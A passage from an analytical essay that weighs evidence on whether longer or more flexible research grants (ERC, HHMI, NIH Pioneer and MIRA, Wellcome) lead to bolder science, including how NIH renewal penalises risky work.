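Across all applicants, the estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For established scientists, it was slightly negative but also uncertain. For early-career researchers, it was clearly positive, whether grantees were compared with all rejected applicants or only those rejected at the second stage.

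The early-career result looks less impressive when split into its parts. The next table converts the estimates for finalists into percentages, assuming that 14 per cent of unsuccessful finalists had a highly novel paper beforehand.

| Early-career finalists | Highly novel paper in the five years before | In the five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14% | 11% |
| Funded | 10% | 12% |

The grantees' chance rose by about 2 points, while the rejected applicants' chance fell by about 3, so roughly three-fifths of the grant's apparent benefit comes from the decline among rejected applicants.

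Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that rejected applicants had learned that panels don't reward novelty. Many of them had reason to care what panels wanted, since about 37 per cent of unsuccessful Starting Grant applicants tried again. They seem to have avoided only the most novel work, because their chance of producing a paper in the top 5 per cent for novelty rose. But they may instead have lacked the money for their most ambitious projects.

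If rejection did make people cautious, the estimate overstates the benefit of winning because it also includes the effect of losing. A funder could raise the estimate by making losers more cautious, without getting any more novel research. About half of finalists win, so on this reading the competition would have slightly reduced the amount of highly novel work that finalists did.

The ERC's limits on reapplying could add to this caution. In *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication*, ERC president Maria Leptin says that researchers cannot enter the 2027 competitions if they got a C, the lowest first-stage score, in 2025 or 2026, or a B at that stage in 2026. A researcher who proposes a divisive idea therefore risks being barred from one or two further competitions as well as being rejected this year.

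The early-career result could also have arisen even if the grants had no effect. Highly novel papers are rare, and having one in a given five-year period is partly luck. If panels passed over people who had just had one, the rejected group would tend to produce fewer of them afterwards and the funded group more. Veugelers and colleagues saw no sign that the groups were already on different paths, but that check might miss this. The table is consistent with this explanation, because the main change is that the original gap closes. The result also disappears with the looser definition of novelty and with the measure based on rare combinations.

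On the other hand, the study could have missed some of the grants' benefits. It followed applicants for only five years after the year of the call, and only four for the 2013 competition. Selection takes up part of that time, so most papers from a grant's last years, the years that are supposed to make a long grant worthwhile, would appear too late to count.

Winning a grant also did not make researchers more likely to write a highly cited paper. Veugelers and colleagues attribute ERC grantees' excellent citation records mainly to the ERC choosing researchers who already had such records.

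### The ERC's own evaluations

The ERC justifies its grants largely by what completed projects achieved. *The ERC pioneering years* covers a random sample of about 40 per cent of the projects the ERC funded from its 2007–2013 competitions. Between 2015 and 2022, panels of three or four scientists judged each project two years after it ended, using the original plan, the final report, citation data and the publications. No panel member judged a project they had helped to select.

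The ERC defined a breakthrough as revolutionary work that created or rapidly changed a paradigm, or transformed a field by giving it new tools. The panels judged that 20 per cent of projects produced a breakthrough, 58 per cent a major advance, 20 per cent an incremental contribution and 2 per cent nothing of note. They rated about 65 per cent of projects as high-risk and high-gain, and these were more likely to lead to breakthroughs.

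These are impressive results, but the ERC didn't ask its panels to judge projects funded by anyone else, so there was no comparison group. The panels also rated risk at least seven years after most of the funding decisions, when they knew how the projects had turned out. Knowing that a method worked can make it seem less risky than it was.

The figures raise doubts about how risky the projects were. The ERC defined a project as high-risk if, when funded, it might not reach its goals despite the researcher's best efforts. Yet at least two-thirds of the high-risk projects produced a major advance or a breakthrough, even if every project that fell short of a major advance was high-risk. Either the selection panels were exceptionally good at picking risky projects that would succeed, or the evaluators overrated the projects' risk or results. The sample also left out a few projects with unusual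 histories, including some that ended early. Times Higher Education's *Fifth of European Research Council grants lead to 'breakthrough'* reports that the ERC concluded after an earlier round that it was taking a "moderate amount of risk".

The evaluators wanted applicants to manage risk better by testing the critical hypothesis early where they could and preparing contingency plans. This is sensible advice for running a project, and advocates of staged funding would agree, but it could disadvantage an applicant whose main idea can't be tested until the third year.

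### Why the ERC stopped asking about risk

In 2024 the ERC stopped asking its selection panels to look for "high-risk, high-gain" projects. Leptin (2024) calls the phrase confusing in *Evaluation of research proposals*. She argues that ground-breaking research can have a fairly high chance of success if a researcher's early data suggest that an exciting new approach will probably work. She prefers to ask whether a proposal is ambitious, creative and original.

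This is a good reason not to reward risk for its own sake. But without that reward, researchers whose ideas are too uncertain to have promising early data have a weaker claim on the money. The ERC's 2027 work programme still lists high-risk research among its aims, and Leptin writes in her slides on the changes that the ERC "will always encourage risky research".

Other changes could help researchers with novel records. Applicants now list up to ten achievements of any kind and explain why they matter, and panels no longer give the researcher a numerical score. From 2026, the first stage uses a five-page outline of the idea. According to the University of Cambridge's *ERC changes eligibility and evaluation alongside new ERC Plus scheme*, this lets panels concentrate then on how ground-breaking and ambitious the idea is. These changes should reduce the old penalty if it came from quick judgements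 based on citations and journals, but they may only postpone it to the second stage if it came from wanting feasible projects.

### Comparisons with shorter grants and block funding

Veugelers and colleagues compared ERC grantees with people who didn't win, most of whom presumably had other support, but didn't record how long those other grants lasted. Their early-career estimate therefore combines the effects of more time, funding of up to €2 million, and the prestige of an award that can help a young scientist get a permanent job. The prestige may matter a good deal. They cite research on another early-career grant, which found that winning it greatly improved the chance of later funding, and that what winners achieved with the first grant didn't explain the improvement.

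Two interview studies of the ERC reached different but compatible conclusions. Laudel and Gläser concluded in 2014 that the ERC was a genuine innovation that made excellent research possible. Luukkonen, who interviewed panel members and chairs in 2012, concluded that peer review partly held back truly innovative work. A grant can give its holders unusual freedom even if the panel is cautious about who gets one. But researchers' accounts of that freedom can't show how much of it came from the length of the grant.

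Wang, Lee and Walsh compared competitive project grants in Japan with block funding, which institutions distribute internally. According to a summary by Veugelers and colleagues, the project grants favoured novel ideas from senior researchers and men over those from junior researchers and women. This is another sign that higher-status researchers receive more trust in funding competitions, but it is weak evidence about grant length, because the two types of funding differ in who controls the money and how researchers get it.

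None of these studies holds both size and prestige constant. Comparing three-year with five-year ERC Starting Grants would be better, because the yearly maximum is the same for both, so they can have the same prestige and yearly budget. However, applicants choose the length, and those who ask for three years probably propose different projects.

### The new seven-year grant

Under the 2027 work programme, the ERC's standard grants still last up to five years, and its Synergy Grants, for groups of two to four lead researchers, last up to six. The longest award, the ERC Plus Grant, opened to applicants in 2026. It runs for four to seven years and pays up to €7 million as a lump sum. A researcher can hold only one ERC Plus Grant in a lifetime, and the ERC expects to award about 30 a year, compared with about 1,000 standard grants.

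The ERC says the seven-year grant is for projects that go beyond what its other grants can support, such as attempts to transform a field or open a new one. The grant is also part of Choose Europe, an EU initiative to attract researchers, and the ERC's president presented it to the European Parliament as a way to draw talent to Europe and keep it there. Neither reason depends on evidence that seven-year grants produce bolder work than five-year grants.

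Panels for the ERC's longest grant will give past achievements more weight than they do for the standard grants, because they expect applicants to be leaders in their field. This could make it harder for unconventional researchers to get the grant, since in the ERC's early competitions a strong citation record greatly helped applicants, while a record of highly novel work hurt their chances.

Unlike the standard grants, ERC Plus has the same maximum however long the project lasts. A four-year project could receive €1.75 million a year and a seven-year project €1 million, compared with €500,000 a year for a five-year Advanced Grant before extra funding. Comparing the new grants with the old ones would therefore mix the effects of time and money again. It would be closer to a test of time alone to compare long and short ERC Plus projects, which have the same prestige and the same maximum. With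 30 awards a year, though, it would take a long time to collect enough of them.

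## What awards to people rather than projects show

The best-known evidence that patient funding leads to bolder research comes from HHMI, which picks scientists and lets them choose their own problems. After their appointment, HHMI's investigators published about twice as many very highly cited papers as one would expect from similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. But HHMI gave them more time, money and freedom together, and it had picked them because they were already exceptional. Several other awards to people have different terms, and comparing them helps a little to show what mattered.

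### What HHMI offered that NIH didn't

Azoulay, Manso and a third researcher followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They chose HHMI because its terms resemble the contract that Manso's theory recommends for encouraging exploration.

| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years for most, 3 or 7 for some | usually 3 to 5 years |
| Money | salary and a research budget, about $1 million a year by 2020 | about $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007, though a lab can hold several |
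| Freedom | the scientist can change projects at will | the money is for a particular project |
| First review | lenient | as strict as any other |
| Renewal | five papers, a short plan and an interview; six weeks | a detailed proposal; at least three months |
| Feedback | an expert panel, and yearly meetings with other investigators | written comments on applications, of uneven quality |
| After losing support | two-year phase-down | the money stops |

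(The figure for HHMI's money is José Luis Ricón's, from an essay on Nintil. Direct costs are what a grant pays for the research itself, leaving out the university's overheads.)

HHMI's investigators believed the first review was lenient, and the renewal decisions support this belief. HHMI ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second. The number of papers a scientist had published, however highly cited, made no measurable difference to the first decision. At the second, each extra paper in the most-cited 1 per cent raised the chance of renewal by about 5 percentage points, roughly twice as much as an extra paper of any kind. In the two-method example, an 85 per cent chance of renewal regardless of early results would be close to a guarantee.

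A scientist on a five-year term who failed the first review received two more years of support during the phase-down, which gave them time to find other money without closing the lab. Most investigators could therefore count on at least about seven years of support. HHMI still has a two-year phase-out, according to its *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*.

### What changed after appointment

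Azoulay and colleagues used 393 winners of five American prizes for young life scientists as a comparison group. The juries for these prizes also choose people over projects, but the money is only about a third of a typical R01 and comes once, so the winners still need NIH grants to run a lab.

HHMI's investigators had stronger records from the start, with an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each person's chance *p* of an HHMI appointment. They based it on the highly cited papers the person had published as head of a lab, along with NIH funding, career age, sex, degree and type of lab. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

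*p* / (1 − *p*)

so that someone with a 50 per cent chance of appointment counts nine times as much as someone with a 10 per cent chance. They dropped four investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance, which left 69 and 348. Their preferred estimate is a difference-in-differences, like the one in the ERC study, with these weights added.

The table converts their estimates into the percentage by which HHMI's investigators outdid the prize winners.

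| Papers | Simple comparison | Change over time, unweighted | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Most-cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

People usually quote the bottom right figure, 96 per cent, but sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 23 to 215 per cent. The effect is largest for the most-cited papers with every method. We would expect this if investigators were taking bigger risks, but also if HHMI were very good at spotting exceptional scientists.

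Riskier research should also produce more failures. In an adjusted comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found that investigators published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than the least-cited paper of their earlier career. This is limited evidence of risk-taking, because the method allows no before-and-after comparison and, without adjustment, the two groups averaged almost exactly the same number of these papers, about 3.5 each. Investigators also published about 26 per cent more papers overall after similar adjustment, so each of their papers was less than a tenth more likely to do this badly. When Azoulay and colleagues instead counted papers in the least-cited quarter of the whole field, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. None of these figures include projects that ended without a paper.

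The evidence on changes of topic is firmer, though the differences between the groups are modest. About 8.5 per cent of the keywords on HHMI investigators' papers from 1998 to 2006 had already appeared on their papers from 1986 to 1994, compared with 10.4 per cent for the prize winners, so both groups had moved far from their earlier topics, the investigators slightly further. The investigators' keywords were also newer to science, by about 2.7 per cent of their average age. The average keyword was about 23 years old, so the difference is about seven months. Ricón reads the estimate as 0.027 years, rather than as a proportion, and calls it negligible. Seven months is still a small difference, and in the unweighted comparison it is not distinguishable from zero.

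NIH reviewers rated R01 applications from HHMI investigators worse than those from prize winners. Between 2003 and 2008, the investigators averaged 178 and the prize winners 162, on a scale where 100 is best. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH review crowds out exploration, but they admit that investigators with HHMI funding may have put less work into their applications.

The timing may be the most useful result for a funder deciding how long to wait for results. Investigators and weighted prize winners published at about the same rate for three years after appointment, and the gap appeared only after four or five. A funder who compared the two groups at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that HHMI's money had no effect. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay. Some said they had been eager to start something new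 immediately, but others had waited until their first renewal before branching out, so even a lenient review may have kept some people cautious until it was over.

### Did HHMI simply choose better scientists?

Azoulay and colleagues couldn't include everything HHMI's jury knew about the candidates in their model, but they give several reasons to think this did not produce the result. After weighting, the prize winners and the HHMI investigators were on similar paths before the appointments. The two groups were also alike in how new their topics were and how widely other journals cited them, so HHMI had not obviously picked people who were already more exploratory. Scientists couldn't apply to HHMI at the time but were nominated by their universities for a small number of places, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists selected themselves into the program.

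Ricón is not persuaded, arguing on Nintil that nobody could tell from citation counts and funding totals who would become an HHMI investigator, and that one would want to read the candidates' papers or visit their labs. The model of HHMI's choices did fit poorly, scoring 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. Ricón thinks what the model missed was mostly good judgement; the poor fit would be harmless if it were chance. He adds that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly. Who trained the candidates may be another missing factor. In The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program*, the neuroscientist Cory Miller complained that the vast majority of HHMI's investigators had trained in the lab of an earlier one.

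Ricón also noticed that the prize winners' output of highly cited papers fell after the date of the appointments, which Azoulay and colleagues don't explain. He compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns, where some of the best records belong to people who were lucky. Suppose scientists of lasting talent produce three hits every five years, while others usually produce one but have just had a lucky spell and produced three. The two kinds look identical on paper. If 70 per cent of HHMI's choices have lasting talent, because its jury can partly tell the difference, but only 40 per cent of the matched prize winners do, the average number of hits over the next five years is:

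- investigators: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4
- prize winners: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

Investigators would have a third more hits even if the award had no effect at all.

The three-year delay counts somewhat against this explanation, because luck should run out as soon as the matching stops, opening the gap at once. But if the jury could spot people who were still improving, the gap would widen slowly, much as it did. Some of HHMI's apparent benefit is probably real, since the groups were similar in many respects, but I'd put little weight on its exact size.

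### Why the study can't isolate length

Even if HHMI's award caused the whole improvement, the difference in grant length may have been too small to explain it. Azoulay and colleagues say the typical R01 lasts three years, but they base this on grants that began as far back as the 1970s. Ricón points out that fewer than one in ten R01s now run for three years or less. If the prize winners' grants lasted four years, most HHMI investigators' first terms were only a year longer.

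HHMI set the length of investigators' first terms by academic rank. The 15 per cent on three-year terms were assistant professors, and the 15 per cent on seven-year terms were full professors. Any difference between these groups, of about eleven people each, could come from age, experience or job security rather than from term length.

A more obvious rival explanation is that HHMI investigators had much larger budgets. They did not publish more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the findings on changes of topic don't depend on how much people published. Large budgets could also have helped attract talented students. HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.14 scientists who later won one of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.23 for the control group, so some of the new ideas in HHMI labs may have come from better recruits.

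The prestige of an HHMI appointment seems to matter less. In a separate study, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang looked at citations to papers that investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. These citations should have jumped if other scientists cited people more just because they had joined HHMI, but they rose only slightly.

### The Pioneer Award

Of the awards that combine terms differently, NIH's Pioneer Award comes closest to offering HHMI's freedom without its long funding period. NIH created it in 2004 for scientists who want to start a new line of research. According to NIH, in 2019 it paid $700,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years to a single lead researcher, who had to spend at least 51 per cent of their research time on the project for the first three years. Applicants supply three references but need no preliminary data. Reviewers interview the applicants,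 and NIH lets winners adjust their projects as they go.

Most R01s run for four or five years, so comparing Pioneers with R01 holders holds grant length roughly constant. The fullest evaluation, which Ricón describes on Nintil, covered 35 Pioneers from the award's first three years. The evaluators compared them with matched R01 holders, HHMI investigators, finalists who did not win the award, and random sets of R01s that cost as much as the Pioneer programme. They also had 94 experts rate 1,923 of the researchers' most important papers for impact and innovation.

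Pioneers and HHMI investigators ranked about equally at the top, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random R01 holders. The experts rated a Pioneer paper at the 25th percentile about as highly as a matched R01 holder's paper at the 75th. The typical Pioneer paper got no more citations than the typical paper from a matched R01 holder, but the Pioneers' average was much higher because a few of their papers were cited extremely often.

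For what the award cost, though, NIH could have funded enough ordinary R01s to produce about twice as many papers and, in most of the random sets, more total citations. Whether the award was worth the money depends on how much more a funder values one very important paper than several decent ones.

The finalists nearly won, so they should be the best comparison group, but their citation records were already slightly weaker than the winners'. Most finalists also went ahead with their research without the award. An earlier evaluation found that 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants had done at least part of the research they proposed, and 24 per cent had done all of it, using other grants or no grant at all. Work that would have happened anyway can't be credited to the award, though the award may have let people do more of it, or do it sooner.

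That earlier evaluation also provides a rare direct count of failures. Of 21 Pioneers asked how their research had gone, six (29 per cent) considered their project a failure and seven had changed their plans. That failure rate among scientists of this quality suggests that the projects carried real risk, although nobody asked R01 holders the same question.

Pioneers did about as well as HHMI's investigators, even though Pioneer funding ended after five years and Ricón puts the median length of HHMI support at 16 years. He asks whether HHMI is too generous or whether its extra years produce the very best papers. Experts did rate HHMI's papers somewhat higher. But HHMI's investigators were also markedly younger than the Pioneers and did more basic research, with less work aimed at treating patients, so the comparison can't show whether the extra years made the difference.

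### MIRA

Myers and Tham illustrated their estimates with the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), a 2015 award that combines more time with less money. It comes from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that funds basic biology. A MIRA supports a researcher's whole programme within the institute's field, and the holder gives up other NIGMS grants in return. NIH's notice for early-career applicants, *PAR-23-145*, lists greater stability for researchers among its aims because this "could enhance their ability to take on ambitious scientific projects".

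NIGMS's *Application, Review, Funding, and Demographic Trends for Maximizing Investigators' Research Awards (MIRA)* (2019) reports that researchers who had held large NIGMS grants took an average cut of 12 per cent in their yearly budget but got five years of funding where an R01 gave four. Five years at 88 per cent of the old budget is worth 4.4 years at the full rate, so the promised total rose by 10 per cent. For early-career researchers, even the yearly budget was larger, with a median of $250,000 in direct costs from a MIRA compared with $210,000 from an R01.

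MIRA's stability comes at least as much from renewals as from the extra year. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* describes a promise that NIGMS will generally reduce the budget of a disappointing MIRA and not end the grant altogether. When the first awards came up for renewal, 86 per cent succeeded, according to Seger (2022), in *NIGMS Council Highlights MIRA Success and Efforts to Foster Inclusivity*, compared with 45.3 per cent of R01s. For established researchers the rates were 94 and 48 per cent. Counting one renewal decision, and ignoring second attempts, an established researcher could expect this many years of support:

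| Terms | Expected years |
|---|---|
| Four-year R01, 48% renewal | 4 + 0.48 × 4 = 5.9 |
| Five years, 48% renewal | 5 + 0.48 × 5 = 7.4 |
| Four years, 94% renewal | 4 + 0.94 × 4 = 7.8 |
| Five-year MIRA, 94% renewal | 5 + 0.94 × 5 = 9.7 |

The higher renewal rate alone adds slightly more expected time than the longer term does. The renewal rate may be higher partly because NIGMS initially offered MIRAs to established researchers only if they already had two R01s or one large one.

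*NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) summarises the institute's early results. Established MIRA holders published significantly more papers a year than matched R01 holders. Early-career researchers from the first few rounds did too, but those from later rounds did not, perhaps because they had had less time. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH, which eased a worry that they would replace their lost money there.

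These results suggest that well-funded researchers can accept less money per year in exchange for security without becoming less productive. They provide little evidence about risk-taking, because someone who used MIRA's freedom to start a difficult project might publish less for several years, which would count against the award in the evaluation. Researchers who applied may also differ from those who didn't. Only 27 per cent of the established researchers eligible in the first three years applied, and matching on past records can't show why the others stayed away.

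A better comparison with current R01 holders may no longer be possible. In 2025 more than 70 per cent of the researchers with R01-type funding from NIGMS had a MIRA, according to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. The remaining R01 holders may have unusual reasons for not switching.

### Longer awards that nobody has compared

Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, lengthened its awards more than NIH did. Its Investigator Awards, which it closed in 2021, provided up to about £3 million over as long as seven years but paid no salary, according to Wellcome's *Investigator Awards in Science (Closed)*. When Wellcome announced the first winners, its director at the time, Mark Walport, told Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* that the best approach was to support "the brightest minds" and give them flexibility, resources and time. Applicants who asked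 for seven years couldn't say what they would be doing after the second or third, so Wellcome chose them largely for their vision.

The Discovery Awards that followed last up to eight years and average £3.5 million, according to Wellcome. An average award spread over eight years would pay about £440,000 a year, close to the £430,000 a year of a full seven-year Investigator Award. But Discovery Awards can go to teams, usually of two to eight people, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wellcome Discovery Awards Cambridge guidance*, so one researcher's share may be much smaller.

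Ricón found little evidence on whether the Investigator Awards had worked, and there seems to be no published comparison of Discovery Awards with shorter grants. Even the earliest eight-year Discovery Awards are still running. Canada may have missed a better opportunity to study awards to people. Its main health research funder spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year Foundation Grants to people, then ended them because they were shared unequally between men and women, fields and institutions. Ricón could find no analysis of their effect on the science.

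HHMI's move to seven years could have provided the most direct evidence, because it lengthened an award whose other features were already in place. HHMI announced the change in 2017, hoping for more risk-taking. In 2018 it appointed the first 19 scientists under the new terms from 675 eligible applicants, according to ASCB, a society for cell biologists. Each was to receive about $8 million and a guaranteed two-year transition period, bringing the guaranteed minimum to about nine years.

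HHMI does not appear to have published an evaluation of the change, and it would be hard to do one well. The 2018 group's first terms ended only in 2025, and papers from the last few years have had little time to gather citations. HHMI has also increased the award to about $11 million and opened it to scientists at any later stage of their career. The group is also very small, with 19 people. Azoulay and colleagues' margin of error was already wide with 69 investigators and would be nearly twice as wide with 19 (√(69/19) ≈ 1.9), so even a doubling in the number of top papers might not stand out from chance.

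### Which features have evidence of their own

Tolerance for early failure is the only one of HHMI's distinctive terms that an experiment has separately shown to increase exploration. In that experiment, the subjects ran a lemonade stand rather than doing research. Myers and Tham's survey looked at length separately and found that it made little difference to professors. No study has compared real awards to people that differ only in length.

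Each of these programs combined freedom to change projects with other features. Pioneer awardees also had large budgets and were selected for new directions in their research, MIRA holders had longer terms and safer renewals, and HHMI investigators had all four. The only evidence on detailed feedback and the phase-down comes from HHMI, where nobody has separated their effects from those of the money.

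The Pioneers' results suggest that outstanding work doesn't require a term longer than five years, at least for scientists who can find other money when the award ends. MIRA suggests that security can be worth a small cut in yearly budget. On this evidence, if a funder could change only one thing about a five-year project grant, it would do better to relax its rules on changing direction, or its first renewal decision, than to add two years. This is a judgement about which explanation fits best, and a good trial could overturn it.

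NIGMS would be well placed to run a randomized experiment. It made 651 MIRA awards in its first three years, more than nine times the number of HHMI investigators in Azoulay and colleagues' main analysis. It could give every winner the same yearly budget and randomly assign terms of four or seven years. Separately, it could require a random half of the winners to get approval before changing projects. Comparing the four groups would show the effects of grant length and of freedom to change projects, and whether each matters more in combination with the other. To find the failures that don't appear in citation data, NIGMS would also have to ask every winner, as the Pioneer evaluators did, which projects had failed.

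## Does renewal favour safe, visible results?

HHMI's first review was lenient, but most researchers have to compete for renewal, and shorter grants make them compete more often. If panels renew risky work less readily than safe work, short funding cycles should end more of it, even if researchers don't anticipate the penalty. If they do anticipate it, they may also stop proposing risky work. There is fairly good evidence that NIH renews risky grants less often, but much weaker evidence on how researchers respond.

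### How risky grants fare at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01s and closely similar grants from 1980 to 2015. NIH renewed 45 per cent of them. The renewed grants averaged 8.1 papers, against 7.0 for the others, and 12 per cent had a paper in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 7 per cent of the others.

They had also lasted longer, 4.4 years on average against 3.2, so their holders had more time to publish. That doesn't prove that longer grants are easier to renew, because NIH may give longer terms to stronger proposals. But time does limit what a panel can see, because about a fifth of the papers that acknowledge a grant come out more than a year after it ends, usually too late for the renewal decision. With a shorter grant, more of the results would presumably appear too late.

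To estimate the penalty for risk, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the safest and riskiest tenths of grants with those in the middle, using their four measures. They adjusted for the researcher's age, sex, degree, citations and past funding, as well as the institution, the year, the length of the cycle and the review panel. The table gives the differences in renewal rates in percentage points.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth against the middle | Riskiest tenth against the middle | Gap between safest and riskiest | Gap after also adjusting for the papers' number and quality | Gap at second and later renewals |
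|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

(For disruption, the groups are grants whose most disruptive paper ranked in the bottom or top tenth of all biomedical papers that year.)

The gaps of 4 to 11 points are between the riskiest and safest tenths, so a researcher doing fairly typical work has less at stake. Moving from the middle to the riskiest tenth lowers the renewal rate by 1 to 4 points, while moving to the safest tenth raises it by 3 to 9. On every measure, the increase is larger than the decrease.

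Weaker publication records seem to explain some of the penalty. When Azoulay and Greenblatt adjust for the papers each grant produced, the gaps for extreme tails and disruption shrink by more than half. They warn that this adjustment can mislead, because risk-taking itself affects what a researcher publishes. The penalty for pivoting gets larger after the adjustment, so weak records can't explain it.

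Researchers who pivot may have lower renewal rates because they prefer to apply for a new grant, since anyone who doesn't apply for renewal is recorded as not renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most people do apply, because NIH funded 34.5 per cent of renewal applications in 2015 and a similar share of all the grants in their sample, 35.9 per cent, won renewal that year. But people who pivot could still apply less often than everyone else. Their better evidence is that the penalty for pivoting was about the same whether the grant proposal was close to the researcher's earlier work or further from it. Even researchers who had told NIH they were changing direction, and won money to do it, were less likely to get a second grant for the work.

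Novel grants were more likely than others to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for risky grants. This seems to conflict with the record of the ERC's panels, which tended to reject applicants with highly novel records. One difference is that an R01 panel deciding on a renewal can see that the new combination of ideas has produced papers. The studies also measure novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt look for recent keyword pairs, so a grant on a fashionable topic would count as novel. They suggest that funders, who are expected to support new ideas, may favour kinds of novelty that aren't very risky.

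Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are correlations. They infer risk from results, so a mediocre lab with a few poor papers can look like a lab that took risks and had bad luck. They calculate that unmeasured differences between researchers would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain the penalty away, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

They also saw only grants that had already won funding once. They think the true penalty is larger, because the boldest proposals may never have been funded. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Azoulay proposed using NIH's application records to look for the penalty when projects first compete for funding, and running randomized trials of changes to peer review.

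### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty for risky work at renewal may be reasonable. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that researchers can be overconfident about their own projects, and that public funders have to show politicians steady success. A higher bar for risky work could also save money by stopping failures from which nobody learns anything, as advocates of staged funding want reviews to do.

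But they give two reasons to think NIH's penalty is excessive. One is that it tends to be largest where panels know least. Nobody can say much in advance about the value of research on a very new topic, or by someone with a short record, so funders have more to learn from trying it and should accept more risk. Instead, among grants of above-average novelty, the penalty was nearly 60 per cent steeper for pivoting and about 20 per cent steeper for extreme tails, with no clear difference for disruption. New investigators also faced a larger penalty on most measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller one, though there were too few of them to be sure. In a more recent summary, Azoulay and Greenblatt are suitably cautious, writing that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

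The other reason is that risky grants did well if they won renewal. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants that meet it should turn out better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, the most disruptive group had about twice as many citations from patents as those in the middle. The riskiest tenth had 46 per cent more when risk was measured by extreme tails and 36 per cent more when it was measured by pivoting. The difference for standing out was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

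This second argument is less convincing, because renewed risky grants could do better on average even if panels applied the same standard to everyone. Suppose every safe project is worth 6, risky projects are worth either 2 or 10, and the panel renews anything above 5. The renewed risky projects average 10 and the safe ones 6, even though the panel has no bias against risk. The patents also cite the same papers that Azoulay and Greenblatt used to measure risk, so one spectacular paper can make a grant look both risky and valuable. With extreme tails, adjusting for the grant's papers reverses the result, and the safest tenth has the most patent citations.

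The penalty on risky work might come from reviewers' own caution or from the way funders combine their opinions. In an experiment in *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored proposals after reading mock comments from another reviewer, and a proposal's risks predicted their scores better than its strengths did. But *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) found that scientists prefer projects that divide reviewers, which suggests that averaging scores may hold back risky work more than reviewers' tastes do. If so, a funder could reduce the penalty by letting one enthusiastic reviewer outweigh two doubtful ones, without lengthening its grants.

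### Whether researchers play safe in advance

A penalty for risk at renewal would end risky projects, but it would deter researchers from starting them only if they knew about it. Many scientists seem to believe that funders hold them back. Some of the most quoted evidence for this comes from Fast Grants, an emergency fund for COVID-19 research that started in April 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours and made more than 260 grants that year. It looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers strongly supported, and didn't require all of them to agree.

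a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), written by the fund's founders, reports a survey of the recipients. If they could spend their existing funding however they liked, 78 per cent would change their research programme "a lot". Their programmes would become more ambitious, according to 81 per cent, and 62 per cent would work outside their usual field. But only 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people think unlikely, and this is the answer closest to risk-taking as opposed to ambition.

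The recipients weren't typical scientists. To be eligible, they had to be running their own labs or research programmes and already working on COVID-19. They had sought out an unconventional funder, and its reviewers had chosen them from more than 6,000 applications. Only 81 people answered the poll, which came from a funder that had just helped them and was openly critical of NIH. The question was also about freedom to spend money, which a long grant with strict rules would not provide. So the survey is good evidence that some very capable scientists feel constrained, but it doesn't show that renewal is the cause.

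The next application probably does matter for scientists who hold an R21, a small, short NIH grant. The grant is meant for exploratory research, but scientists use it to prepare for an R01. Stephan and Franzoni, also writing for Brookings (2023), argue that this gives R21 holders a strong incentive to finish and publish quickly, which would defeat much of the purpose of an exploratory grant. They infer this from the incentives and did not track what R21 holders chose to do.

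No study seems to have followed researchers' choice of projects as a grant renewal approaches. The closest evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment that helps decide how much public research funding each British university gets. In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues studied nearly 3.6 million publications by UK researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline had substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and both trends reversed abruptly afterwards. The same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK, according to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research new study shows*, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect differences between researchers.

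Deadlines clearly affect what researchers publish and when, but it is less clear that they affect what researchers start. The quick recovery after each deadline suggests that better papers were already on the way, and that researchers had put easier ones first or hurried some out. A grant renewal could have a stronger effect, since a researcher who loses one may have to lay off staff, whereas a poor REF result mainly hurts the university. Groen-Xu expects researchers with too little time to stick to established topics and easier journals, but thinks that those with too much may slack off or carry on with ambitious projects that aren't working.

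### How the penalty adds up

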